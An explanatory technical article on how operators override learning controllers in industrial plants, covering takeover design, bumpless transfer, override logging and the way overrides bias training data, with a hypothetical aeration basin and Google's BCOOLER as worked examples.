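# Operator overrides of learning controllers in process plants: safety mechanism and source of training data

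## Control loops, learning controllers and the ways an operator can override them

An operator override occurs when a person running an industrial plant replaces or limits what an automatic controller would have done. The operator may give the controller a different target, narrow the range it can use, switch it off, or work a valve, pump or heater by hand. Chemical plants, water works and cooling systems all allow overrides, and manual operation is common. *Addressing Controllability Challenges in Aeration Systems* (Lee, Hatcher, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of wastewater facilities still run in manual, bypassing even their basic control loops.

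A conventional controller usually has the same settings after an override as before. A learning controller may not, because it adjusts itself using records of how the plant behaved, and those records include the override. An override that protects the plant can therefore change how the controller behaves later, for better or worse.

### The layers of plant control

At the bottom of a plant's control system are the instruments that measure temperature, flow or concentration, and the valves, pumps and heaters that act on the process. Above them sit control loops, each of which tries to hold one measurement at a target value, the setpoint. Most use the PID algorithm (proportional, integral, derivative). In the form that Budzynski (2024), in *Total ammonia aeration control (TAAC) theory*, gives, the controller's output is

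u(t) = K_P·e(t) + K_I·∫e(t)dt − K_D·dy/dt + bias

where y is the measurement and e is the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement. The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the measurement is moving. The three gains K set the weight of each term, and engineers tune them loop by loop.

A supervisory layer above the loops chooses their setpoints, usually to save money or energy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes learning controllers at both levels. Some tune or augment the PID loop, and others choose setpoints for the loops underneath. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) makes the same division for heating and cooling systems. The layer matters for overrides because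 an operator can remove a learned part that only chooses setpoints and still have a working loop.

Safety shutdown systems are separate from these layers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes trips from interlocks in its guidance on control systems. A trip detects that the plant has passed a safe operating limit and brings it to a safe state. An interlock blocks hazardous commands from either an operator or the control system. HSE expects both to be sufficiently independent of process control. Where safety depends on an operator acting, HSE gives one in ten as the typical assumption for the chance that the operator fails to take the correct action, and says exceptional care in design and training might reduce it to one in a hundred. An override is therefore a fallible safeguard, and a plant with a serious hazard also needs a trip.

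HSE's text, which is undated and cites standards from the 1990s, describes a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel". Such systems are no longer novel, but official guidance is still cautious. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Most of its examples of AI on the plant floor are models that detect faults, predict maintenance needs or advise operators, rather than control the process directly.

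### Manual, automatic and cascade

The mode of a loop determines where its setpoint and output come from. Endress+Hauser's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus temperature transmitter* manual defines automatic mode as one in which the user supplies the setpoint and the PID algorithm computes the output. In manual mode the user sets the output directly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Empirical Process Control* adds that the measurement keeps updating in manual mode, and that the algorithm restarts from the current setpoint and output when the operator returns the loop to automatic. In cascade mode a higher-level controller, which Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes* calls the primary loop, supplies the setpoint.

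A clamp is an upper or lower limit on a setpoint or an output. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* instruction, for example, has separate clamps for each, plus limits on how fast either may change.

Vocabulary differs between vendors. ISA's *Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) Algorithms and Performance* (2023) notes that no standard yet fixes the terminology, although PID controllers are more than a century old. "Override" is especially ambiguous. On Rockwell Automation equipment, it names a mode that only a program can request. In a troubleshooting guide from AIChE (2020), an override controller is a second automatic controller that takes control of a valve when, for example, a liquid level gets too high. HSE's "override management" concerns people disabling a trip, which removes protection. An operator override of a learning controller differs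 from all three because a person acts on the controller and the trips stay active.

### A learned controller on an aeration basin

In a hypothetical wastewater plant, blowers push air into a basin where bacteria use the oxygen to convert ammonia to nitrate. Every five minutes, a learned controller chooses a dissolved oxygen setpoint between 0.8 and 3.0 mg/L. A PID loop below it moves the air valve to hold that setpoint. The aim is to use as little blower energy as possible while keeping ammonia in the effluent (the outgoing water) under its legal limit.

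The set-up resembles real practice. Plants have generally held oxygen at around 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L, according to Budzynski, and aeration commonly uses half of a plant's energy. Many full-scale plants already have an upper control loop that chooses the oxygen setpoint from an ammonia measurement, which often cuts aeration energy by 15 to 25%. The learned controller replaces that loop.

The saving is possible because the conversion rate levels off as dissolved oxygen (DO) rises. Budzynski plots this effect with a half-saturation constant of 0.5 mg/L, so the rate is proportional to DO/(0.5 + DO). That fraction is 0.62 at 0.8 mg/L, 0.80 at 2.0 and 0.86 at 3.0. Raising DO from 2.0 to 3.0 therefore increases the conversion rate by only about 7%, while lowering it from 2.0 to 0.8 reduces the rate by about 23%. A good controller lowers DO during the hours when the basin can tolerate that reduction.

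Reinforcement learning is one way to find them. It is a family of methods that improve a controller by trial and outcome, and it needs only a few terms:

- The state, s, is what the controller receives as input: here oxygen, airflow, incoming flow, ammonia and the time of day.
- The action, a, is what it chooses, here the oxygen setpoint.
- The reward, r, is a score for each step. In the basin it could be the cost of five minutes of blower energy, counted as negative, with a large further deduction whenever ammonia exceeds the limit.
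- The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use the word interchangeably with "feedback controller".

The remaining term is the value function Q(s,a). It gives the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the controller has good estimates of Q, it picks the setpoint with the highest value. (Bloor and colleagues write the same mathematics with costs to minimise, so their signs are reversed.)

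Q has to include future penalties because an action's consequences arrive late. *From Step Tests to Soft Sensors* (2026), a Virginia Tech study of full-scale plants, describes basins where a feedback controller responds only after a surge of ammonia has passed through the aeration system. A low setpoint saves energy at once, but any ammonia penalty comes later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per five-minute step, a penalty three hours away still counts for about 70% of its size.

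Such a controller usually learns in two stages. It first trains on logged data from the plant's past, then continues to adjust on the live plant, which is called fine-tuning. RLCore's commercial product RLTune starts with a year or two of a utility's operating history and then adapts continuously on top of the existing controls, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. This kind of learning has no built-in assurance of safety, so clamps, trips and operators have to provide the protection. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees intrinsic to model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant, as "none".

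The behaviour policy is the mix of controllers and people that produced the logged data. In the basin's history, it might include years of a fixed setpoint, several shifts of operators with their own habits, and earlier versions of the learned controller. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that is running, so it needs data from that policy. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another produced, so it can use old plant records.

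Two standard algorithms show the difference. Both nudge Q after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ·(value of next state) − Q(s,a)]

Here α is a small learning rate. SARSA, an on-policy method, takes the value of the next state from the action that actually followed, while Q-learning, an off-policy method, takes it from the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the controller chooses 1.0 mg/L at 14:00 and an operator raises it to 2.2 mg/L at 14:05. If the log records 2.2 as the next action, SARSA updates the value of the 14:00 choice using the estimated value of the 2.2 mg/L setpoint, while Q-learning uses that of the highest-scoring setpoint.

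Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true optimal values only with sufficient exploration, meaning that the data keep covering every action in every state. An operator who never lets the basin fall below 1.5 mg/L breaks that condition for all states below that level.

### Four ways to override it

The proposed action is the learned controller's output, and the executed action is the one applied to the plant. Without an override, the two are equal. Even then, the executed setpoint is only a target, which the plant may not reach. At the Blue Plains plant in Washington, Lee and colleagues found air valves in one zone above their controllable range 77.8% of the time, so the control loop often had little capacity left to reach its setpoint.

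The mildest override is a new setpoint. For example, the learning controller proposes 1.1 mg/L and the operator enters 2.2, which switches the PID loop from cascade to automatic. The learning controller still receives every measurement and can keep computing proposals, but the loop no longer uses them. If the log records 2.2 as the action, the learning controller also gets a valid example of what that setpoint does in that state. It cannot observe the ammonia level that 1.1 would have produced.

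Clamping is less visible. Suppose the operator sets a floor of 1.5 mg/L before a holiday weekend. Proposals above 1.5 pass unchanged, so the controller keeps partial control and the learner still gets the results of its own choices there. Proposals of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 all become 1.5. A learner that stores its proposals as the actions will attribute the results of 1.5 to all three, and its estimates of their value will drift towards equality. A clamp can also stay in place for weeks after the operator sets it, with no later entries in the event log to show that it is still active.

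Switching the learned layer off is a takeover, an override in which the controller loses control entirely. In the basin, the PID loop then keeps running at a fixed setpoint of 2.0 mg/L. Budzynski reports that engineers widely prefer feedback designs because the oxygen loop remains as a backup if the upper loop fails or is switched off. Building that fallback and handing control back smoothly is a separate design problem. During the takeover, the learner still has all the measurements and can refine its estimate for 2.0 mg/L. But because the setpoint stays the same all day, the data provide no comparison between setpoints, which the controller needs to choose one.

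In the most complete takeover, the operator puts the PID loop itself in manual and holds the air valve at, say, 45% open. The learned controller's setpoint then has no effect. The data still include oxygen, airflow, valve position and ammonia, so a model can learn from them how air affects the basin, but they no longer contain an oxygen setpoint that anyone chose.

Hours of manual operation can look like perfect control in the training data. AIChE explains that most loops use setpoint tracking, which makes the setpoint follow the measurement while the loop is in manual so that the loop restarts smoothly. In a cascade, the upper controller's output also copies the lower loop's setpoint. If the learned controller is set up the same way, both its logged output and the loop's setpoint will match measured oxygen exactly. The upper controller's mode doesn't reveal the problem, since it can still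 read "automatic" while the loop below is in manual, so the data has to include the status of both.

### Protection, missing evidence and a message from the operator

In the simplest case, the operator replaces 1.1 with 2.2 and ammonia stays under the limit. The override may have prevented a violation, but it removed the evidence of whether one would have occurred, which statisticians call censoring. It also carries information about what the operator wants, or at least what the operator would not accept. The same override has all these effects, so an engineer cannot keep the protection without the effect on the data.

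The missing evidence is hard to reconstruct. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) tests a simulator trained on plant records by changing only the planned controls in two periods of operation. Shifting the oxygen setpoint by 0.2 changed simulated ammonium far more than opening the valve by ten percentage points. However, more oxygen did not consistently lower ammonium in the simulation, and the paper does not treat the results as validated causal effects. A learner that uses such a model to fill in the outcome of 1.1 is therefore guessing. Overrides also cluster in the hours when operators are worried, so evidence is missing when it would be most useful.

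The operator's override is also ambiguous, because the log entry is the same whatever the reason for it. RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, gave WaterWorld the example of an NFL game, when the operator knows that the load will rise and the software lacks that information. In that case 2.2 reflects better information. It could equally reflect a bad sensor. At Blue Plains, the ammonia-based controller appeared to be within 10% of its target 74% of the time, but that figure fell to 29% once Lee and colleagues corrected the probe readings against laboratory samples. The operator could also be impatient. AIChE describes operators who move setpoints to speed up a loop instead of letting it work.

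RLTune does not learn directly from what operators do when they take manual control, its co-founder Martha White told WaterWorld. It learns from operators indirectly, because the historical data it starts with contain many of their decisions.

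## Building the takeover path and recording each override

Before a learned controller starts running a plant, its engineers have to decide who may override it, what runs the plant after an override, how control is transferred, and who can give control back. They should design the log at the same time, because a switch that protects the plant can still leave a record that doesn't show what the controller had proposed.

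### Who may override, and what takes over

Operators on shift need the authority to switch the learned controller off without asking anyone, and automatic checks should be able to do it too. Only one party should be able to switch it back on, because on the aeration basin a mistaken switch-on can lead to an ammonia violation, while a mistaken switch-off wastes some blower energy. Suppliers' software may run in the cloud, which complicates this arrangement. CISA advises owners to use the supply contract to set when AI features can be turned on and off, and to give the operator that control.

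*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, warns that when shared control is ambiguous, each party may expect the other to act. The basin's control screen should therefore always show whether the learned controller, the fixed setpoint or a person is determining the airflow.

The switch belongs in the plant's control system, outside the learning software, so that it still works when that software hangs or loses its network link. A timer should trigger the same switch if nobody notices the fault. On the basin, where a new setpoint is due every five minutes, the timer could switch to the fallback after two missed setpoints.

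Whether a person or a fallback controller should take over depends mostly on how much time the process allows. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and inexpensive. If a process has to keep running, a person can respond only if the plant can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

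The basin can't shut down because sewage keeps arriving, but ammonia problems take hours to develop. So it makes sense for the fallback controller to take over at once and for an operator to adjust it afterwards. The fallback holds oxygen at 2.0 mg/L, which the operator may want to raise to 3.0 during a heavy load.

The fallback also depends on the same oxygen probe as the learned controller. If the probe reads too high, the PID loop will close the air valve and starve the basin of oxygen while its display shows the target of 2.0. The operator then has to put the loop in manual and set the valve directly, so a takeover path that ends at the fallback controller can't deal with this fault.

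### Changing hands without a jump in the valve

If the incoming controller's first output differs from the outgoing controller's last, the valve jumps. The usual cause is the integral term of the PID algorithm, which adds up past error. Engineers call a transfer without a jump "bumpless."

In an invented example, the oxygen setpoint is 2.0 mg/L, the measurement is 1.5 mg/L and the valve is 45% open when an operator puts the loop in manual and leaves the valve where it is. If the algorithm keeps calculating in the background with an integral gain of 1 percentage point per mg/L per minute, the error of 0.5 mg/L adds half a point every minute. This build-up, called integral windup, brings the calculated output to 60% after 30 minutes, and the valve will jump by 15 points when the operator returns the loop to automatic.

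The remedy is to calculate the integral term backwards at the moment of return, so that the total matches the valve's actual position. With a steady measurement the derivative term is zero, which leaves

I = u_manual − K_P·e − bias

With a proportional gain of 10 points per mg/L and no bias, I = 45 − 10 × 0.5 = 40. The loop's first output is 5 + 40 = 45%, where the operator left the valve, and it then rises by half a point a minute.

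Setpoint tracking also removes the jump, by making the error zero. But the loop then restarts with a setpoint of 1.5 and holds the basin there until it receives a new one.

Windup can occur without any takeover. If the valve is fully open and oxygen is still too low, the integral term keeps growing even though the valve can't open further. When the load falls, the valve doesn't start to close until the integral term has come back down. The standard fix is to stop integrating while the output is at its limit.

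A learned controller can resume from the wrong setpoint after an override, even if it has no integral term. Some controllers search for the next action near the previous one. If such a controller treats its own last proposal as the previous action, it starts searching from that proposal instead of from the setpoint the operator was holding. It therefore needs the executed action as an input.

The setpoint can also jump when the operator hands control back. If the operator has been holding 2.2 mg/L and the learned controller now proposes 1.2, a ramp of 0.1 mg/L every five minutes spreads the change over ten steps. During the ramp, the executed setpoint still differs from the proposed one, even though the controller has formally resumed control. The log has to mark those steps, or the plant will appear to have departed from the proposed setpoint for no reason.

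### How BCOOLER gained and lost control

Google's data centres had a takeover path of this kind by 2018. A 2016 system had only recommended cooling settings, and operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which sent actions directly to the data centre every five minutes. The local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them.

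Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules and heuristics then took over. If a constraint was violated, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30% compared with the historical baseline, within operating limits they had deliberately kept narrow.

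When controllers only recommended actions, an operator could reject a recommendation by ignoring it. Under direct control, the action goes ahead unless the operator intervenes. The absence of an override in the log is therefore weak evidence that the operator agreed, since they may not have looked.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe how they adapted the approach to ordinary buildings. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on a controller called BCOOLER. It ran the chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning, at a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

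Every five minutes BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 candidate combinations, used an ensemble of ten neural networks to predict the energy use and side effects of each, and discarded any that it predicted would break a limit. From the rest, it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty for uncertainty, but 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain one. The team retrained the networks every day.

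The building's existing rule-based controller, the Sequence of Operations, ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch to admit them. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than the tolerable amount or produced no action. The developers and the building management provider could also disable BCOOLER by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume.

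A log should record what triggered each takeover as well as the takeover itself. The empty action set, for example, could result from a software bug or from constraints that conflicted so badly that no candidate action survived. In several control steps the cause was conflicting constraints, which the developers and Trane then relaxed. Removing BCOOLER from control also helped the team find faulty data. In none of these takeovers had an operator judged a particular setting to be bad, so a learner that treated them as such judgements would draw the wrong conclusion.

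To measure energy savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's after-effects wouldn't count towards the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the constraints about as often as the rule-based controller did.

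Those are fairly demanding comparisons, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers before the trials. The advantage was smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran near capacity and there was less to optimise. At one site, the advantage also grew over time, which could be due to more training data, software fixes or the cooler autumn weather.

Daily alternation also tested the takeover path, because the fallback controller ran every other day and any fault in it would soon have become visible. In a permanent installation, the fallback may go unused for months, and moving a probe or replacing a blower in that time could introduce a fault that nobody notices. Running the basin on its fixed setpoint for one scheduled day a month would test the fallback and provide a comparison with the learning controller, but would give up that day's savings.

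BCOOLER requires a person to re-enable the controller. Under the more general definition in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), every intervention instead ends after a set time or event, and the automated system then takes over again.

Both rules are useful on the basin. A new setpoint or a clamp for a holiday weekend should expire at a set time, with a warning beforehand, because an operator can easily forget it. A takeover after a violation should last until a person ends it. Otherwise the learned controller could return automatically once the fallback had brought ammonia down, and the same proposal could cause the same violation an hour later.

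### What current rules and guidance ask for

CISA and its partner agencies published their voluntary guidance on machine learning, language models and AI agents in industrial control on 3 December 2025. They ask owners to provide failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also ask owners to set thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI system, to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system in emergency and safety procedures.

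These requests fit BCOOLER's design well, except the one for a human in the loop, because an operator who can intervene but doesn't approve each setpoint is supervising the loop from outside. The guidance allows for this to some extent by suggesting added intervention points at safety thresholds or changes of state. On the basin, for example, a rule could require the operator's confirmation before the controller goes below 1.0 mg/L.

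The EU AI Act's binding rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The supplier must enable them to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

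The stop button should halt the learned controller but keep the basin's blowers running, because stopping them would deprive the bacteria of oxygen. The safe state is therefore a PID loop operating at a fixed setpoint.

It is doubtful that Article 14 would cover the basin. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it's unclear whether treating wastewater counts as supplying water. The controller would also have to be a safety component, a term that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed in July 2026. A system used only to optimise performance in respects unrelated to safety no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the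 resulting category as a narrow gateway.

An energy-saving aeration controller with independent trips below it is probably out of scope. A learned controller that doses chlorine into drinking water would be much harder to exclude, because an overdose could harm people directly.

The duties are not yet in force, even for systems inside the category. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components inside regulated products. It also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter to a municipal utility. A plant that buys a controller now could easily still be using it on any of those dates, so an override path that meets Article 14 is a sensible purchase requirement in borderline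 cases.

### Why people who rarely take over do it badly

A takeover depends on the operator's skill as well as a working switch. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice an operator needs to take over well. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

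Knowledge of the plant's current state fades much faster than skill. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has not had this time and has to act on very little information.

Watching the screen doesn't solve this, because even motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, according to studies of vigilance. Automatic control can make the problem worse by compensating for a developing fault until it's too large to correct. On the basin, a slowly failing blower could stay hidden while the PID loop opens the valve a little further each day. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and an alarm on unusual valve positions would help make such a fault obvious.

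Her paper argues from earlier studies in plants much less automated than today's, and it doesn't estimate how much worse a particular crew will perform. Lost skill also matters less at the basin than in her hardest cases. When an operator raises the setpoint from 1.1 to 2.2, the PID loop still moves the valve, which is the part that takes skill. The loss matters most when a bad probe forces the operator to set the valve by hand, which may happen only once a year. CISA's guidance, published more than four decades after her paper, also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need during AI failures.

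Bainbridge's preferred remedy was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that isn't practical, she recommended simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noted that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least experience from ordinary work.

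For the basin, an operator could choose the oxygen setpoint for an hour on quiet days and practise controlling valves and handling storms on a simulator. Another useful exercise, from CISA, is to check an AI system's output against other sensors or what staff can see and hear. A practice hour on the live plant also enters the training data, so it must be labelled as practice in the log. Otherwise, the operators will appear to object to the controller at the same time every week.

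*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a takeover button gives little protection if the operator lacks information, training, access or time. It recommends that the screen at handover show the current state, the detected hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. It also recommends measuring how long takeovers take, and how well they turn out, under realistic workload. An operator who is handling several other alarms will respond more slowly than one in a demonstration.

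### What to record

The log has to be detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct what happened. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals mostly with robots, sets a useful minimum. For each step, the record should show who acted, why control changed, and which later outcomes can count as evidence about the earlier decision. Without these details, people could count the same rescue by an operator as a safety success, as training data, and as proof that the machine worked autonomously.

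Recording overrides takes two linked records. The step record gets a new row every five minutes with the proposed setpoint, the executed setpoint, the mode of each control layer and any clamps in force. The event record describes each override as a whole. The step record makes a forgotten clamp visible, because the clamp appears in every row until someone removes it.

The table shows an invented event record from the basin, in which an operator overrode the controller to raise the setpoint before a heavy load.

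| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Override | No. 318, new setpoint | System |
| Start | Tuesday 14:05 | System |
| Return of control | Tuesday 17:35, ramp complete at 18:20 | System |
| People | Operator 12 started and ended it | Login |
| Proposed action | 1.1 mg/L at 14:05, then 41 more proposals between 1.0 and 1.3 | System |
| Executed action | 2.2 mg/L throughout | System |
| Mode | Learned controller running but disconnected; oxygen loop from cascade to automatic | System |
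| Clamps | None beyond the normal range of 0.8 to 3.0 mg/L | System |
| Trigger | Operator action, no alarm active | System |
| Reason code | Expected load | Operator |
| Comment | Dairy emptying its tanks at 15:00, phoned ahead | Operator |
| State before | Oxygen 1.1 mg/L, ammonia 0.9 mg/L, valve 38% open | System |
| State at return | Oxygen 2.2 mg/L, ammonia 1.0 mg/L, valve 57% open | System |
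| After-effects | Highest ammonia up to 20:35 was 1.3 mg/L | System |
| Controller version | 4.2 | System |

The proposal at 14:05 deserves special treatment because it is the only one of the 42 that the controller made in a state its own actions had produced. By 16:00 the operator's extra air had changed the basin, so a proposal of 1.0 then doesn't mean the controller would have held 1.0 all afternoon. It might have raised the setpoint itself once ammonia began to climb.

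The record of the executed action has to come from the plant's control system, because the learning software may not have it. BCOOLER's building management system, for example, could modify an action during its safety checks before passing it to the equipment. The executed action would then differ from the proposed one even though no operator had intervened. CISA also asks that the AI system have an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. If the controller writes its setpoints through an operator's login, nobody will be able to tell later which of them made a change.

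The record continues for three hours after the return because ammonia responds late. Luo and colleagues excluded two hours after each handover for a similar reason. The right period depends on the plant, and engineers can estimate it from how long a setpoint change keeps affecting the measurements.

A trigger and a reason are different facts. The trigger is the event that started the takeover, such as a violated limit, a missed proposal or a person's command, and software can record it reliably. The reason is someone's explanation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, draw a similar line for robots: a record that a gripper missed a cup gives the outcome, but the cause could be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement. On the basin, a short list of reason codes would be enough:

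- Expected load: the operator knows about a change that the controller's inputs don't yet show.
- Suspect sensor: the operator doubts a measurement.
- Equipment or maintenance: part of the plant is unavailable or behaving differently.
- Too little margin: the operator accepts the measurements but considers the proposal risky.
- Too slow or unstable: the operator dislikes how the controller is moving the process.
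- Practice or test: the operator has no objection to the proposal.
- Controller fault: the software failed to produce a usable proposal.
- Unknown.

Each code suggests a different repair. "Expected load" suggests that the controller lacks an input, perhaps the dairy's discharge schedule. "Suspect sensor" means the data may be wrong both before and during the override, because the bad readings began before the operator reacted. Only "too little margin" and "too slow or unstable" are direct criticisms of the controller's choices.

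Operators will sometimes pick the wrong reason code, especially if they have to choose one during an emergency. Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers in a log without noticing what they are, and a compulsory menu encourages the same inattention. The software should fill in everything it can and prompt the operator for the reason when control returns to the controller. "Unknown" must be an acceptable answer, since a missing reason is more useful than a guess recorded as fact. A supervisor can review a sample each month and correct the codes, keeping the original entries.

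### Recovering overrides from old plant records

Most plants that adopt a learned controller have run for years without such a log. They usually have an audit trail of operators' commands and a historian, a database of measurements and events from the control system. In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues at the equipment maker ABB tested ways to recover manual interventions from these records. They used six months of data from a medium-sized power plant that stores 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year.

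ABB's method first groups commands issued close together in time into one case. It then compares the plant just before the case with its normal condition, using moving averages of the signals involved. Any signal that differs from normal by more than a threshold becomes a candidate cause. Finally, it clusters similar cases and extracts the usual sequence of steps, which an expert checks before operators see it as guidance. ABB aimed to preserve operators' know-how, so the method doesn't by itself produce training data for a controller.

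For the basin, the same approach would begin with every recorded change to a setpoint, a limit or a mode. Because the audit trail records only changes, an engineer has to carry each value forward until the next change to recover the state at every five-minute step. Setpoint tracking can also change a setpoint that nobody has touched, so the engineer has to remove those changes before counting overrides.

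Grouping commands into cases by time requires a judgment about the largest gap to allow within a case. Suppose an operator entered 2.2 at 14:05, raised it to 2.4 at 14:50 and returned control at 17:35. A maximum gap of 30 minutes splits these commands into three cases, one hour gives two, and three hours gives one. The three-hour setting would also merge the override with an unrelated pump test at 16:00. Schmidt and colleagues were still working on the best length for this window. They also had no settled way to locate an event in the plant when the equipment naming scheme didn't show where it occurred.

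The search for causes has a harder limit, since it can only find reasons that affected the measurements. A phone call prompted the override before the dairy's discharge, when every signal on the basin was normal. The method would find no cause, or would select some signal that happened to be unusual that afternoon.

The proposed action often cannot be recovered either. Before the plant had a learned controller, there was no proposal to record. If an earlier version was running but nobody stored its output, engineers may be able to recompute the proposal by rerunning that version on the archived inputs, but only if they kept the exact software and every input it used. If the controller sometimes explored at random, as BCOOLER did, they also need the original random numbers. Where any of these is missing, the recovered record should leave the proposal blank, mark the start and end times as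 inferred, and give the reason as unknown.

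## How periods in manual distort the plant record

Even a complete override log can make a controller's proposals look much safer than they are, because operators stop the worst ones before they do any harm. Three separate faults cause the distortion:

- Censoring: the outcome of the proposed action is missing.
- Selection bias: operators override mostly in dangerous conditions, so the cases they leave alone are safer than average.
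- Confounding: the operator acts on something that also affects the outcome. If the log lacks that information, as with a phone call about an incoming load, an engineer cannot adjust for it.

### One thousand proposals on the basin

Suppose the learned controller on the aeration basin proposes a low oxygen setpoint 1,000 times, 200 of them under high load. The invented figures below show what happens if every proposal goes ahead and if operators replace 150 of the proposals with a high setpoint.

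| | High load | Normal load | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low setpoint proposed | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Ammonia breaches if nobody intervened | 120 (60%) | 40 (5%) | 160 (16%) |
| Cases overridden | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Cases left alone | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Breaches in cases left alone | 30 (60%) | 40 (5%) | 70 (8.2%) |
| Breaches in overridden cases, at the high setpoint | 15 (10%) | none overridden | 15 (10%) |

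The true risk of the low setpoint is 16%. The log doesn't contain that figure, because in 150 cases the low setpoint never ran. The 850 cases that operators left alone give 8.2%, about half the true risk.

This error comes from selection bias. High load accounts for 20% of the proposals but only 6% of the cases operators did not override. Censoring alone would not cause the error. If operators had overridden 150 cases at random, say for practice on a fixed timetable, about 16% of the other 850 would still have ended in a breach. The engineer would have less data, but the estimate would be right on average.

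*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the general form of the mistake. The engineer wants P(Y=1|X), the probability of a breach given the recorded inputs X. A model trained only on cases where the operator let the proposal go ahead (D=1) estimates P(Y=1|X, D=1) instead. For the basin, if load is not among the inputs, P(Y=1|X) is 16% and P(Y=1|X, D=1) is 8.2%.

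The log also contains 150 cases in which operators used the high setpoint, all under high load, and 15 of them ended in a breach. The high setpoint cut the risk in these cases from 60% to 10% and prevented about 75 breaches. Its 10% breach rate is still higher than the low setpoint's 8.2%, because 94% of the low-setpoint cases ran under normal load. A controller that learned from a direct comparison of the two rates would lower the oxygen to protect the ammonia limit.

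An engineer also has to decide which risk the model should predict. With operators on watch, the basin has 85 breaches in 1,000 cases, or 8.5%. That is the right figure for forecasting next year's violations, while 16% is the right figure for deciding whether the controller can run unattended at night. The 8.2% is wrong for both purposes. *Prediction meets causal inference*, a paper on clinical risk models, makes the same point about patients who start treatment after the prediction. Different ways of handling that treatment can give very different risks, so researchers should choose one in advance instead of accepting the software's default.

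### When the log lacks the operator's reason

Because the log in the table includes the load, an engineer can compare high-load cases with each other and find the correct figures of 60% and 10%. This works only if the 50 high-load cases that operators left alone resemble the 150 they overrode.

Suppose operators also act on information that the log doesn't record. In half of the 200 high-load cases, a factory phones ahead about a discharge, and the low setpoint would then breach the limit 90% of the time. Without a call the figure is 30%, so the average is still 60%. Operators override all 100 cases with a call and 50 of those without. The remaining 50 cases all lack a call, and 15 of them end in a breach. The logged risk under high load is therefore 30%, half the true figure, even though the engineer has compared cases that are as similar as the data allow.

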